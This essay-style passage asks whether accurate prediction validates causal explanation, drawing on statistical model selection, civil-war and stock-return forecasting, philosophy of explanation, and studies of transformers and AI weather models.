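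Watts, Beck and colleagues argue in *Explanation, prediction, and causality* (2018) that even social scientists with no interest in forecasting make predictions, stated or not, whenever they make a causal claim, so it is fair to hold them to the accuracy of those predictions. For example, the coin researchers' claim about negative ratings implies that a seller with 8 complaints would get about 11% less on average for identical pennies than an otherwise similar seller with 2.

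In his slides *Prediction, Causation, and Interpretation in Social Science*, Watts argues that researchers should state causal explanations before the outcomes are known, or at least test them on held-out data. He thinks this is necessary because social scientists tend to accept an explanation if it is plausible, and a clever author can usually find a plausible explanation for known outcomes.

Watts and colleagues also recommend measuring progress in social science by how well its models predict. They point to fields of AI in which many teams work on the same task and compare their results. They also think forecasting problems are more common in social science than people realize. Still, Watts accepts held-out data as a test, so researchers who offer explanations can meet his requirement to predict without forecasting.

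Friedman links causal claims to forecasting by arguing that any conclusion about policy rests on a prediction of what will happen if the government does one thing rather than another. People who argue over a minimum wage mostly agree that they want to reduce poverty but disagree about whether the law would do it. Dawid has similar reasons for treating causal models as an extension of ordinary probability models. In *Probability, Causality And The Empirical World*, he objects to "worrying metaphysical aspects" of popular approaches to causation and prefers one based on decisions.

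However, people usually see the outcome of only the option they choose. If the hospital gives the drug to everyone, nobody can score a forecast of how many would have died without it, and a model that got this number badly wrong could still have a perfect record. A randomized trial lets the hospital score forecasts for both options, but a good forecasting record gives no reason to run one.

A focus on forecasts can also lead people to overlook actions they could take. Narayanan and Salganik discuss the models that US courts use to predict which defendants will miss their trial if released. Many defendants miss court dates for innocent reasons, such as having to look after a child. Even with a very accurate forecast, the court would still be choosing whom to lock up, when it could have offered childcare.

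Some causal questions are about the past rather than a future choice. A court may have to decide whether a patient who died without the drug would have lived with it. The court can estimate a probability from the hospital's records, but no later observation will show whether that patient would have lived.

### Past events and distant ones

The claim that forecasting is the ultimate aim becomes empty if its supporters count a statement about the past as a forecast of what someone will find. Friedman's prediction about 1906 would then be a forecast of what someone will find in the records. But any statement can be tested only after someone has made it, so a census and a historical explanation would also be forecasts.

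It's also unnecessary, because researchers can always compare competing models of past events by how well each predicts events not used to build it, as Riddlell notes in *Prediction Before Inference*. A historian could hide some of the dated letters in an archive, build a model to date letters from their wording, and check it on the hidden ones. This would test the model even if it were of no use for anything written in the future.

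Conversely, a prediction about the future can add little to what we know about the past. Hardt and Kim (2022), in *Is Your Model Predicting the Past?*, ask whether a model predicts what will happen to an individual or repeats patterns that existed before that person was born. They propose simple tests, called backward baselines, to measure how much of a model's performance comes from such patterns. If a model forecasts a child's future income mainly from her grandparents' circumstances, its forecasts may score well but contain little information about her in particular.

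Forecasts of the distant future pose a different problem from past events, because their outcomes will come too late to help. Even elections are slow, since the US elects a president only once every four years. Doubling the record of nearly 20 elections that researchers now use would take almost 80 years. Weather forecasters get new results every day, which is one reason they can settle disagreements by comparing accuracy.

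A model's good record over short periods is only limited evidence that it will forecast well over long ones. Suppose one model has the number of pensioners growing by 2% a year and another by 1.8%. Their forecasts for next year differ by 0.2%, which ordinary variation could easily hide, but their forecasts for 40 years' time differ by 8%. A pension fund has to set its contributions now, so it can't wait to see which is right. Most of the people who will retire by then are already alive, though, so the fund can check each model against a count of them and against what doctors know about why people are living longer.

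## Whether the true model gives the best predictions

A model that leaves out a real influence can predict better than one that includes every influence, as Shmueli shows for linear regression in the appendix to her 2010 paper. A pension fund that knew exactly what determines how long people live would forecast the number of pensioners as well as anyone could. But it has to estimate its model from limited records, and the errors in those estimates can make its forecasts worse than those of a model with fewer factors.

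### Three sources of error

Suppose an outcome Y equals f(x) + ε. Here f(x) is the true average for cases with predictor values x, and ε is a chance deviation that averages zero and has variance σ². A researcher estimates f from a sample and gets f̂(x). Another sample would have given her a somewhat different f̂(x), so let E f̂(x) stand for its average over all the samples she might have drawn. For a new case, the gap between the outcome and her prediction has three parts:

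Y − f̂(x) = ε + [f(x) − E f̂(x)] + [E f̂(x) − f̂(x)].

The expected prediction error is the average of this gap squared. Squaring produces three squares and three cross-products. The cross-products average zero, because the new case's ε has nothing to do with the sample behind f̂, and because f̂(x) is neither above nor below its own average on balance. That leaves

E[Y − f̂(x)]² = σ² + [f(x) − E f̂(x)]² + E[f̂(x) − E f̂(x)]².

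The first term is noise, which remains even if the model is correct and its coefficients are exactly right. Only a better set of predictors could reduce it. The second is squared bias, which comes from giving the model the wrong form. The third is estimation variance, which comes from having only one sample.

Suppose pennies of a certain kind sell for $50 on average, with a standard deviation of $10. A dealer's detailed model gives $50 on average, but its estimates vary from sample to sample with a standard deviation of $6. Its expected squared prediction error is 100 + 0 + 36 = 136. A cruder model is $3 too low on average, but its estimates have a standard deviation of only $4, so its expected squared error is 100 + 9 + 16 = 125. The dealer should use the cruder model because its expected error is lower.

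### Leaving out real predictors

Shmueli's appendix asks when a regression that omits some real predictors will beat the true one. Let the true model for n cases be

Y = X₁β₁ + X₂β₂ + ε.

Y is now the column of n outcomes. X₁ is a table of the predictors that the researcher keeps, with a row for each case, and β₁ holds their coefficients. X₂ is the table of the q predictors she omits, and β₂ holds theirs. The errors in ε are independent, with variance σ². The smaller model has the lower expected prediction error when

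qσ² > β₂′X₂′(I − H₁)X₂β₂,

a result that Shmueli takes from Wu, Harris and McAuley (2007), in *The Use of Simplified or Misspecified Models*. The prime means that rows and columns change places. H₁ is the matrix X₁(X₁′X₁)⁻¹X₁′, which turns any column of n numbers into the fitted values from a regression on the retained predictors. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a column as it is. So (I − H₁)X₂ is the part of the omitted predictors that the retained ones cannot reproduce.

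The left side is the reduction in estimation variance, summed over the n cases, from dropping q coefficients. Each estimated coefficient adds σ² to that sum, so dropping q of them removes qσ². The right side is the total squared bias that results from dropping them. X₂β₂ is the omitted predictors' contribution to each outcome, and the expression sums the squares of the part that the retained predictors miss. Both totals are for new outcomes at the predictor values already in the sample.

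Shmueli lists four situations that favour the smaller model, and each follows from one side of the inequality:

- Very noisy data make σ² large, which raises the left side.
- Small coefficients on the omitted predictors lower the right side, which depends on their squares.
- High correlation lowers the right side too, because the retained predictors can then stand in for the omitted ones. (Correlation among the omitted predictors alone would not have this effect.)
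- A small sample, or a narrow range in the omitted predictors, also keeps the right side low, since it is a sum over cases of squared deviations.

### A worked example

Suppose there is one retained predictor and one omitted predictor, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Let β₂ = 0.3 and σ² = 4. The retained predictor explains 0.8² = 64% of the variation in the omitted one, leaving 36%. The right side is therefore n × 0.3² × 0.36 = 0.0324n, and the left side is 4 for any sample size.

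| Sample size | Right side | Error of true model | Error of smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.62 | 4.160 | 4.112 |
| 124 | 4.02 | 4.065 | 4.065 |
| 200 | 6.48 | 4.040 | 4.052 |
| 1,000 | 32.4 | 4.008 | 4.036 |

With n cases, the true model's average error per case is 4 + 8/n, because it has two coefficients to estimate. The smaller, false model's average error is 4 + 4/n + 0.0324, where 0.0324 is its squared bias. The false model predicts better with 50 cases, but the true model does with 200. The differences are small, about 1% at n = 50, because nearly all of the error is noise.

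For any single omitted predictor, the switch comes where its true t-ratio, the coefficient divided by the standard error, equals 1. In this example that happens near n = 124. The true ratio doesn't reach 2, the usual threshold for significance, until n is about 494. With 200 cases, a researcher who kept only significant predictors would drop this one in about three samples out of four, and her predictions would usually be worse as a result.

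The smaller model predicts better only when data are limited. As the sample grows, the true model's error falls towards 4, while the smaller model's never gets below 4.032. Someone who knew the true coefficients would have an error of 4 at any sample size. So the true model predicts worse at n = 50 because its coefficients are badly estimated, even though its form is right.

The same trade can also improve the estimate of a coefficient, as Wu and colleagues suggest. When the researcher drops the second predictor, the estimate of the first coefficient absorbs part of the second predictor's effect and is too high by 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 on average. But the estimate also varies much less between samples, and at n = 50 its average squared error is 0.138, against 0.222 in the true model. This weakens the link Shmueli draws between explanation and low bias, since a researcher who wanted the most accurate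 estimate of one effect might accept some bias too. However, a nominal 95% confidence interval from the smaller model would contain the true coefficient only about 86% of the time at n = 50, and about 3% at n = 1,000.

She can also average the two models' predictions. At n = 50, an average with a weight of 29% on the true model has an error of 4.103, lower than either model's alone. But the best weight depends on β₂, which she doesn't know.

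### AIC and BIC

For the same reason, nobody can check Shmueli's inequality directly. Researchers often choose between models with one of two criteria that they can calculate from the data:

AIC = −2 log L + 2k

BIC = −2 log L + k log n.

L is the probability (or probability density) that the fitted model gives to the data, k is the number of coefficients and log is the natural logarithm. The researcher picks the model with the lowest value.

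AIC, Akaike's criterion, is aimed at prediction. Its first term is twice the total logarithmic score on the data used to fit the model, which is too optimistic because the coefficients were chosen to fit those data. Akaike worked out that new data from the same source would give a score worse by about 2 per coefficient on this scale, so he added 2k for a model with k coefficients. BIC is aimed at finding the true model, and it approximates the Bayesian marginal likelihood. If one of the candidate models is true, the chance that BIC selects it approaches 1 as the sample grows, a property called consistency.

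Adding one predictor lowers −2 log L by roughly the square of its estimated t-ratio. A researcher using AIC therefore keeps a predictor when its t-ratio exceeds √2, or 1.41. This fits the break-even point in the example, a true t-ratio of 1, because chance adds about 1 to the squared t-ratio on average, bringing it to about 2. With BIC the threshold is √(log n), which is 2.3 for 200 cases and 3.0 for 10,000.

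In the coin study, the t-ratio for positive ratings is 1.4, almost exactly AIC's threshold. The t-ratio for negative ratings is 2.4, which is above AIC's threshold but just below BIC's threshold of 2.5 for 461 auctions.

An irrelevant predictor will pass AIC's threshold in about 16% of samples, however large they are, so AIC isn't consistent. It will pass BIC's threshold in 2% of samples of 200 cases and 0.2% of samples of 10,000. But if a real predictor has a true t-ratio of 2 in a sample of 10,000, BIC will exclude it about 85% of the time, although leaving it out adds four times as much error as estimating its coefficient would.

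Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that no criterion can fully escape this conflict. AIC is "minimax-rate optimal" for estimating a regression function, which means that its worst-case error shrinks as fast as any method's can as the sample grows. Yang showed that no consistent criterion has this property, and neither does averaging models by their Bayesian probabilities. The reason seems to be that a criterion needs a threshold that keeps rising to exclude irrelevant predictors with near certainty. There will always be real predictors just below the threshold, and omitting them adds more error as it rises.

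Statisticians disagree about how much this conflict matters. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) reports that an adaptive criterion, which sets its penalty from the data, can match BIC when one of the candidates is true and AIC when none is, but still can't combine consistency with the best worst-case predictions. *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction* argues that the conflict arises only for an extreme, "even pathological" set of coefficients, and that a criterion can achieve both aims if researchers disregard them. This argument is reasonable for ever-growing samples, since a real coefficient doesn't shrink to stay just under a rising threshold. It is less helpful for a single dataset, where t-ratios between 1 and 3 are common.

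### Civil wars

In large samples, statistical significance and predictive value can differ for another reason. A t-ratio grows with the sample even if the predictor's contribution to each prediction stays the same. With 10,000 cases, the omitted predictor in the example would have a true t-ratio of 9, so any test would detect it, but including it would reduce the prediction error by only 0.8%.

Political scientists met this problem in research on civil wars, where a dataset can cover most of the world's countries over several decades. In *The perils of policy by p-value*, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) took two of the most influential models, one by Collier and Hoeffler and the other by Fearon and Laitin, and compared each variable's statistical significance with its contribution to predictions. They concluded that significance could be a very misleading guide, and that research on conflict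 had produced many significant results but little help in anticipating wars. They also objected to basing policy advice on significant coefficients without asking how well the models predicted.

Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, later tested Fearon and Laitin's model on the decade after 1999, when the original data end. The model uses 11 variables, including income per head, population, mountainous terrain and political instability. Ward and colleagues took each country's estimated probability of a new war in 1999 and calculated how it would accumulate over the years to 2009 for as long as no war broke out. They counted the model as predicting war whenever the accumulated probability passed a threshold. The test covered 1,310 combinations of country and year, and new conflicts began in 40 of them.

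| Threshold | Onsets predicted, out of 40 | False alarms, out of 1,270 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0 |
| 30% | 2 | 29 |
| 10% | 15 | 245 |
| 5% | 24 | 495 |

At the 10% threshold, about 6% of the alarms were correct. That is only about twice the base rate, since conflicts began in 3% of all cases.

The 50% threshold makes the model look worse than it is. Civil wars are rare, and the model gave even Nigeria, the source of both successes, only about a 15% chance of a new war in a single year. A model could get every probability right and still never reach 50%. Accumulating the probabilities also adds false alarms, because a country's accumulated probability rises with each peaceful year.

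A measure that needs no threshold is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with an onset got a higher probability than a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Ward and colleagues report 0.65 for the whole decade, with yearly values from 0.43 to 0.75. Kindel (2016), in *Prediction and cross validation*, reran both models with cross-validation on their original data and got 0.74 for Fearon and Laitin's and 0.81 for Collier and Hoeffler's. So the variables do carry some information about which countries are at risk, though much less about when a war will start. (Some later models appeared far more accurate because of leakage, which gave them information a forecaster would not have had.)

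Kindel's slides attribute the poor predictions to overfitting, but an overfitted model would do well on the data it was fitted to, and the slides describe the models' performance there as strikingly poor. A better explanation is that the models' variables only weakly predict a rare event. This case differs from Shmueli's, since nobody showed that a model with fewer causes predicted better. Fearon and Laitin were not trying to forecast, and their results could be correct about what raises the risk of war and still give little warning of one.

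### Stock returns

Shmueli's result applies more directly to stock returns, which are very noisy. Economists try to predict the equity premium, which is the return on shares minus the return on short-term government debt. From 1872 to 2005 it averaged 4.85% a year in the United States, with a standard deviation of 17.79%. Economists have proposed many variables that might predict it, such as the ratio of dividends to share prices, and in 2001 two of them wrote that its predictability was "now widely accepted".

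Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, retested these variables on data up to 2005. For each year, they estimated a regression using only earlier data, forecast the next premium, and compared the forecast with a simple benchmark, the average premium up to that date. Their out-of-sample R² is one minus the ratio of the regression's mean squared error to that of the average, so it is negative when the average predicts better. They adjusted both this and the in-sample R² for the number of coefficients.

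In the annual data, 12 single-variable models were not significant even in-sample. Four others were, and so was a "kitchen sink" regression that used nearly all the variables.

| Model | In-sample R² | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|
| Book value relative to market value | 3.20% | −1.72% |
| Investment relative to capital | 6.63% | −1.77% |
| Net share issues relative to market value | 8.15% | −5.07% |
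| Shares as a proportion of new shares and debt | 9.15% | 2.04% |
| Kitchen sink | 13.81% | −139.03% |

The kitchen sink model had the best fit of the five and by far the worst forecasts. Its typical error was about 6 percentage points larger than that of the plain average. The cause was estimation variance, which is high when a model has many coefficients and few years of data. The first forecast used only 20 years.

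Estimation variance can't explain all the failures. By the arithmetic of the earlier example, a variable that truly accounts for 3% of the variation in returns needs a little over 30 years of data before it beats the average. If estimation variance were the main problem, forecasts would start badly and improve. Critics argued similarly that such tests have little power to detect a real relationship. Welch and Goyal replied that their models showed the opposite pattern, forecasting well early and badly later. Many of the models owed their earlier success to the oil shock of 1973–75, and none beat the average in the following 30 years. This suggests that the relationships had changed or had never been real. If so, these failures aren't examples of a simpler model predicting better than the true one.

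More sophisticated ways of choosing a forecast didn't help much. Each year, Welch and Goyal selected the combination of variables with the best forecasting record so far, which gave an out-of-sample R² of −22.5%. They also mixed each model's forecasts with the average. In hindsight, some mixture always did better than the average alone, but almost every mixture did worse when they set the weights using only past data. A measure based on consumption, wealth and income had an R² of 16.78% when constructed with data from the whole period, but −4.33% when constructed with only the data available at the time.

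Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, repeated the exercise with data through 2021 and added 29 variables from 26 later papers. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant in-sample, and half of the rest forecast poorly. A few still did reasonably well both in-sample and in forecasting.

A summary of an earlier version of *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, by Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, gives results for individual variables with data to 2020. The proportion of shares in new issues, the only significant success in the annual table above, now had a negative out-of-sample R². A monthly variable from a paper by Kelly and Pruitt had a t-ratio of 3.44 but an out-of-sample R² of −2.21%. A quarterly variable from Pollett and Wilson had a t-ratio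 of only 1.37, below the usual threshold for significance, but an out-of-sample R² of 1.09%. Keeping only significant variables would therefore have meant choosing the first of these two and rejecting the second, which predicted better, though a few of the more than 50 sets of results in the summary would look good by chance.

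## Whether accurate prediction shows that an explanation is right

A model that leaves out real causes can forecast better than the true one, so an accurate forecast is doubtful evidence for the explanation behind it. Many philosophers of science in the mid-twentieth century saw a closer connection, holding that a proper explanation of an event is an argument that could have predicted it.

### The symmetry thesis

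Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, gave this view its best-known form. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it rises, because the glass warms and expands first, leaving more room inside. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass.

Hempel and Oppenheim say this explains the drop because a description of the drop follows logically from general laws about heat and expansion, together with facts about the thermometer. They set four conditions for an explanation: its premises must logically imply the description of the event, include a general law that the argument needs, be testable, and be true.

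Someone who knew the laws and the facts in advance could have used the same argument to predict the drop. Hempel and Oppenheim call the difference between explaining and predicting "pragmatic" because it depends only on whether the argument comes before or after the event. They accept that many everyday explanations could not have been used as predictions. Saying that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed is an incomplete explanation, because nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone.

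Even if this "symmetry thesis" is right, a correct prediction does not guarantee a correct explanation. A valid argument can reach a true conclusion from false premises, and Ptolemy's astronomy often did so. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore required separately that the premises be true.

### Barometers, flagpoles and syphilis

Critics soon found successful predictions that don't explain what they predict. A falling barometer is a good reason to expect a storm, but it doesn't explain the storm. Low air pressure causes both, and the storm would still arrive if someone jammed the barometer's needle.

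Hempel and Oppenheim could reply that barometers are not perfectly reliable, so no strict law connects them with storms. That reply does not work for the flagpole example. When the sun is 30° above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a shadow of 10/tan 30°, or about 17.3 metres. Anyone who measures the shadow can calculate the pole's height as 17.3 × tan 30°, or about 10 metres. Both arguments are valid and use the same true law of optics, but only the first explains its conclusion. The pole is 10 metres tall because somebody made it that size. The logical form of the arguments leaves out the direction of causation, which an intervention can reveal. A longer pole would cast a longer shadow, but moving a lamp to lengthen the shadow would not make the pole taller.

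The philosopher Michael Scriven challenged the other half of the thesis, that any explanation could have served as a prediction. His example was paresis, a late form of syphilis that damages the brain. Only people with untreated syphilis get it, so syphilis seems to explain why a patient has it. But most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so a doctor asked to predict whether one of them would get it should have said no.

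Hempel answered that syphilis alone doesn't explain the paresis, just as buying a lottery ticket doesn't explain winning. Whether he was right depends on whom the patient is compared with. Syphilis explains why he has paresis when his uninfected neighbour does not, but not why he has it when another syphilis patient does not. The civil war models may explain wars in the same limited way. Hempel later defended only the claim that every adequate explanation could have been a prediction, and conceded that the converse was open to doubt.

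Helmer and Rescher (1959), in *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*, accepted the symmetry between explanation and prediction for exact sciences but rejected it for inexact ones, which include medicine, engineering and most of the social sciences. They saw this as an opportunity, because forecasters who don't need the same grounds as an explanation can use expert judgment and simulation. Aligica and Herritt (2009), in *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement*, summarize Helmer as allowing forecasters to rely on local, personal and tacit knowledge without strictly deriving their conclusions from laws. For example, a nurse who can tell which patients will get worse has good grounds for a forecast even if she can't say how she knows. A record of accurate forecasts is evidence that her judgment is good, but it is little evidence about what makes the patients worse.

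### New facts and known ones

A successful prediction can still count in favour of an explanation. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether it counts for more than a fact the theorist already knew. William Whewell thought that it did, and John Stuart Mill disagreed. The usual Bayesian measure of how strongly evidence E supports a theory T is

P(E | T) / P(E | not T),

which compares how probable the evidence is if the theory is true with how probable it is if the theory is false. The date on which anyone learned E does not appear in it.

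The best argument on Whewell's side is that people can adjust a theory to fit what they already know. Suppose a researcher tests 20 independent predictors, none of them related to the outcome. The chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If she then makes up a theory to explain that predictor, the fit is almost no evidence for the theory. If she had named one predictor before looking at the data, it would have had only a 5% chance of being significant.

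A fact tests a theory more severely when the theorist had less freedom to make the theory fit it, and whether the fact was already known is only a clue to how much freedom there was. When Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, it accounted for a drift of 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. The theory had no adjustable constant he could have tuned to get this figure, so the drift was a severe test even though it was old news. Fitting it was arguably as impressive as correctly predicting how much the sun would bend starlight, which astronomers measured in 1919.

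Researchers can also have too much freedom in how they test predictions. In *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, Hofman, Sharma and Watts reanalysed data on how widely Twitter posts spread. They kept the data source and model the same but varied the measure of accuracy and the rules for which posts to include. One defensible set of choices would have let a researcher call the predictions extremely accurate, while another would have left 60% of the variation unexplained. The three researchers recommend that anyone who wants to confirm a hypothesis register the predictions and scoring method publicly in advance.

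Registration can't show which of two explanations is right when both make the same predictions. Researchers can study this problem by training a neural network until it predicts almost perfectly and then testing what else it can do.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law.

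They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its R² was above 0.9999. Then they gave it some further training on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. Newton's law is

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network predicted the forces badly. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best matched its answers, and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't involve distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led them to Newton's law every time.

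Vafa and colleagues found something similar with networks trained on records of Othello games. About 90% or more of these networks' top choices were legal moves. When one of the networks was trained further to reconstruct the board, it often produced an incorrect board that had the same set of legal moves as the real one. The network had little information beyond what it needed for its original task.

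Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the design of the orbit experiment. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, which would have made it hard to work out distances, let alone forces. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use, and measured how well they could read different quantities from its internal activity.

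| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network represented the force almost exactly, as in Newton's theory, when it was given only two positions, but it represented the ellipse, as in Kepler's, when it was given 100. So transformers can represent forces, and the 2025 result is not a general limit on them. But the network with 100 positions predicted more accurately, because a whole curve is less sensitive to noise than two points. Choosing between these networks by accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the one that represented the force less well.

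The difference would matter if, for example, the sun suddenly lost half its mass. By Newton's law, a planet on a circular orbit would fly off and never return, but someone who extended its old path would expect it to keep orbiting. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network needs to learn the underlying mechanism to handle such unfamiliar cases, but their experiments don't test this. Every simulated planet orbited a sun of the same mass, so even the network with an accurate representation of force had no way to learn how force depends on the sun's mass.

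### Predicting people's choices

Psychologists are having a similar argument about a model of human behaviour. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) describes a large language model trained further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contained more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. The resulting model, also called Centaur, was generally better than psychologists' existing models at predicting the choices of people who were not in its training data. It also did well on tasks with a new story, tasks with a changed structure and new kinds of task. Binz and colleagues call it a foundation model of human cognition.

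Critics of Centaur object to the word "cognition". According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. The paper adds that Centaur would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that did not come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly objects that comparing answers can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't, because both could produce the same answers. It also objects that Centaur's supporters assume, without defending the assumption, that matching behaviour is enough.

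These objections are right about what a good match can prove, but psychologists can still use Centaur as Shmueli suggests, to find gaps in their theories. The tests with altered tasks are stronger evidence than accurate predictions of new people doing the original tasks. But they don't show how the model gets its answers, since the underlying language model had already been trained on a vast amount of human writing. A theory of how people choose should also imply what they will do when rushed, tired or distracted, so a harder test would be to predict those effects without training on examples of them.

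### Storms stronger than any in the data

Weather forecasting provides a more practical test. Until recently, the best forecasts came from simulations based on the physics of the atmosphere. AI models that learn from decades of weather data, without being given the equations, now often forecast more accurately. Forecasters want to know whether these models can accurately predict a storm stronger than any in that data.

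Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained versions of the weather model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every sample with sea-level pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics, which excluded nearly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. As a control, they trained another version on the same number of samples but kept the strong storms. They tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the highest category.

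All the versions forecast ordinary weather about equally well. The control also forecast the Category 5 storms fairly well, though it made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms forecast that they would barely exceed the maximum intensity in its training data. When Sun and colleagues started it with a storm already beyond that limit, it forecast that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all of this version's forecasts had pressures above 980 hectopascals, while almost all of the control's fell below 970, the level for Category 5.

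The model did not need examples from the same ocean, though. Versions trained without strong storms from just one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific, still forecast that storms there would intensify, often to Category 5. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their pressure was just as low, because different physical processes drive them.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a basic balance of forces that approximately holds in real cyclones. The forecasts, including those from the version trained on all the data, violated this balance within about 200 km of the storm's centre. That version therefore predicted Category 5 storms fairly well but got part of their physics wrong.

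Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported that AI models underestimated record-breaking heat more than physics-based models did. Newer studies are more favourable to AI. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that Zhang's comparison was unfair. Many AI models give a single forecast and are trained to minimize squared error, which pushes the forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 10% chance of 40°C and a 90% chance of 30°C, the forecast that minimizes the expected squared error is 31°C, which will look much too low if the temperature reaches 40°C.

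Wessel and colleagues instead tested two AI models that produce a range of forecasts on temperatures over land in 2022. These models scored 24% and 21% better than the leading European physics-based system at forecasting, three days ahead, whether a record would be broken. Statistical corrections improved the physics-based system's score by only 14%. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures exceeded every forecast in that system's uncorrected range, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI models.

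This doesn't overturn the result from FourCastNet. Sun and colleagues' control had the same training objective as the version trained without strong storms, so averaging can't explain the gap between them. The two studies also defined novelty differently. Wessel and colleagues counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. London's 40°C in July 2022 was a record there, but a model could have learned about such heat from Seville. Predicting London's heat this way is closer to predicting Atlantic storms from Pacific ones than to predicting a storm stronger than any on Earth.

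Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared AI models with the same European system on 178 tropical cyclones. In 2025, the best AI model forecast a storm's location better than the European system for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score. It still underestimated peak winds. But once they allowed for this, its winds and pressures varied together much as they should, although its training had scored each variable separately. The model had evidently learned some of the structure of a cyclone, at least for the kinds of storm in its data.

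Some researchers now use weather models to explore storms that have never happened. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, looked for small changes to the atmosphere that would have turned Hurricane Fiona of 2022 towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy turned in 2012. They found a storm whose central pressure was over 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Nobody can check this storm against an outcome, so how far an emergency planner should trust it depends on whether the model represents the physics correctly.

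### When conditions change

In each of these cases, a model predicted well under the conditions it had learned from, but it was unclear how well it would predict under different ones. The barometer shows why an explanation helps with that. If a barometer is carried up a 500-metre hill, its reading will fall by almost 6%, more than in most storms. Someone who knows only that low readings precede storms will expect a bad storm, but someone who also knows that the barometer measures the weight of the air above it will allow for the height. *Social Physics* (2026) makes the general point that a flexible model may forecast without identifying a "transportable mechanism", meaning one that still holds elsewhere.

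Conditions can change because someone intervenes or for other reasons. *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science*, a 2021 paper by Hofman, Watts and colleagues, uses this idea to sort research into four kinds. The coin auctions can illustrate each kind.

| | Under the same conditions | After an intervention or other change |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on particular effects or patterns | **Descriptive:** How much less did sellers with more complaints get that summer? | **Explanatory:** How much would six more complaints lower a seller's prices? |
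| Focus on predicting outcomes | **Predictive:** What will this penny sell for next week? | **Integrative:** What will pennies sell for if eBay stops showing complaints? |

Explanatory studies usually stop at estimating an effect, which may account for very little of what happens. Predictive studies account for more but may fail when the rules change. In integrative modelling, researchers try to use knowledge of causes to predict outcomes in new situations. Watts's Computational Social Science Lab describes such work as rare.

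Hofman and colleagues want more researchers to attempt integrative work, for instance by building a model in one setting and testing it in another, or by alternating between explanatory and predictive models. They also ask researchers to label each result by its type and by how fine-grained its claims are. Finally, they recommend registering predictive analyses in advance and setting common tasks for explanatory models, so that rival teams explain the same data and are scored the same way.

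The labels would have helped with the coin study, which was presented as exploratory but drew causal conclusions. Criticism of the proposals has been fairly mild. One critic accepted the scheme as sound but questioned whether prediction can serve the goals of most social scientists. A historian of the French Revolution, for example, has no second case on which to test her account. Even where tests are possible, there may be too few changes of the right kind. A common task also needs an agreed answer to score against, and getting one for a causal effect usually requires an experiment.

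### What a passed test would show

The hospital drug example shows what an integrative test can add. If the doctors keep their existing habits, two very different models forecast the same 205 deaths among next year's 1,000 patients. One uses only the death rates of treated and untreated patients, 25% and 16%. The other separates severe cases from mild ones and treats the difference between treated and untreated patients in each group as the effect of the drug. Accurate forecasts of the total under those habits, however many, would not show which model is right about the drug.

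Now suppose the hospital treats everyone. The first model forecasts 250 deaths and the second 175. Chance would typically move the total by only about 11, so a result of 178 would be strong evidence for the second model over the first. Northcott's demand that an explanation's credibility rest on empirical success makes most sense for tests like this one, which a wrong explanation is likely to fail.

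Even an accurate forecast would not prove that the drug saved lives. If the hospital also hired more nurses that year, the nurses might have prevented some of the deaths. Leaving a random group of patients untreated would deal with this problem, because both groups would benefit from the nurses. A failed forecast can mislead too. If 70% of next year's patients were severely ill instead of 50%, 225 would die even if the second model were exactly right about the drug.

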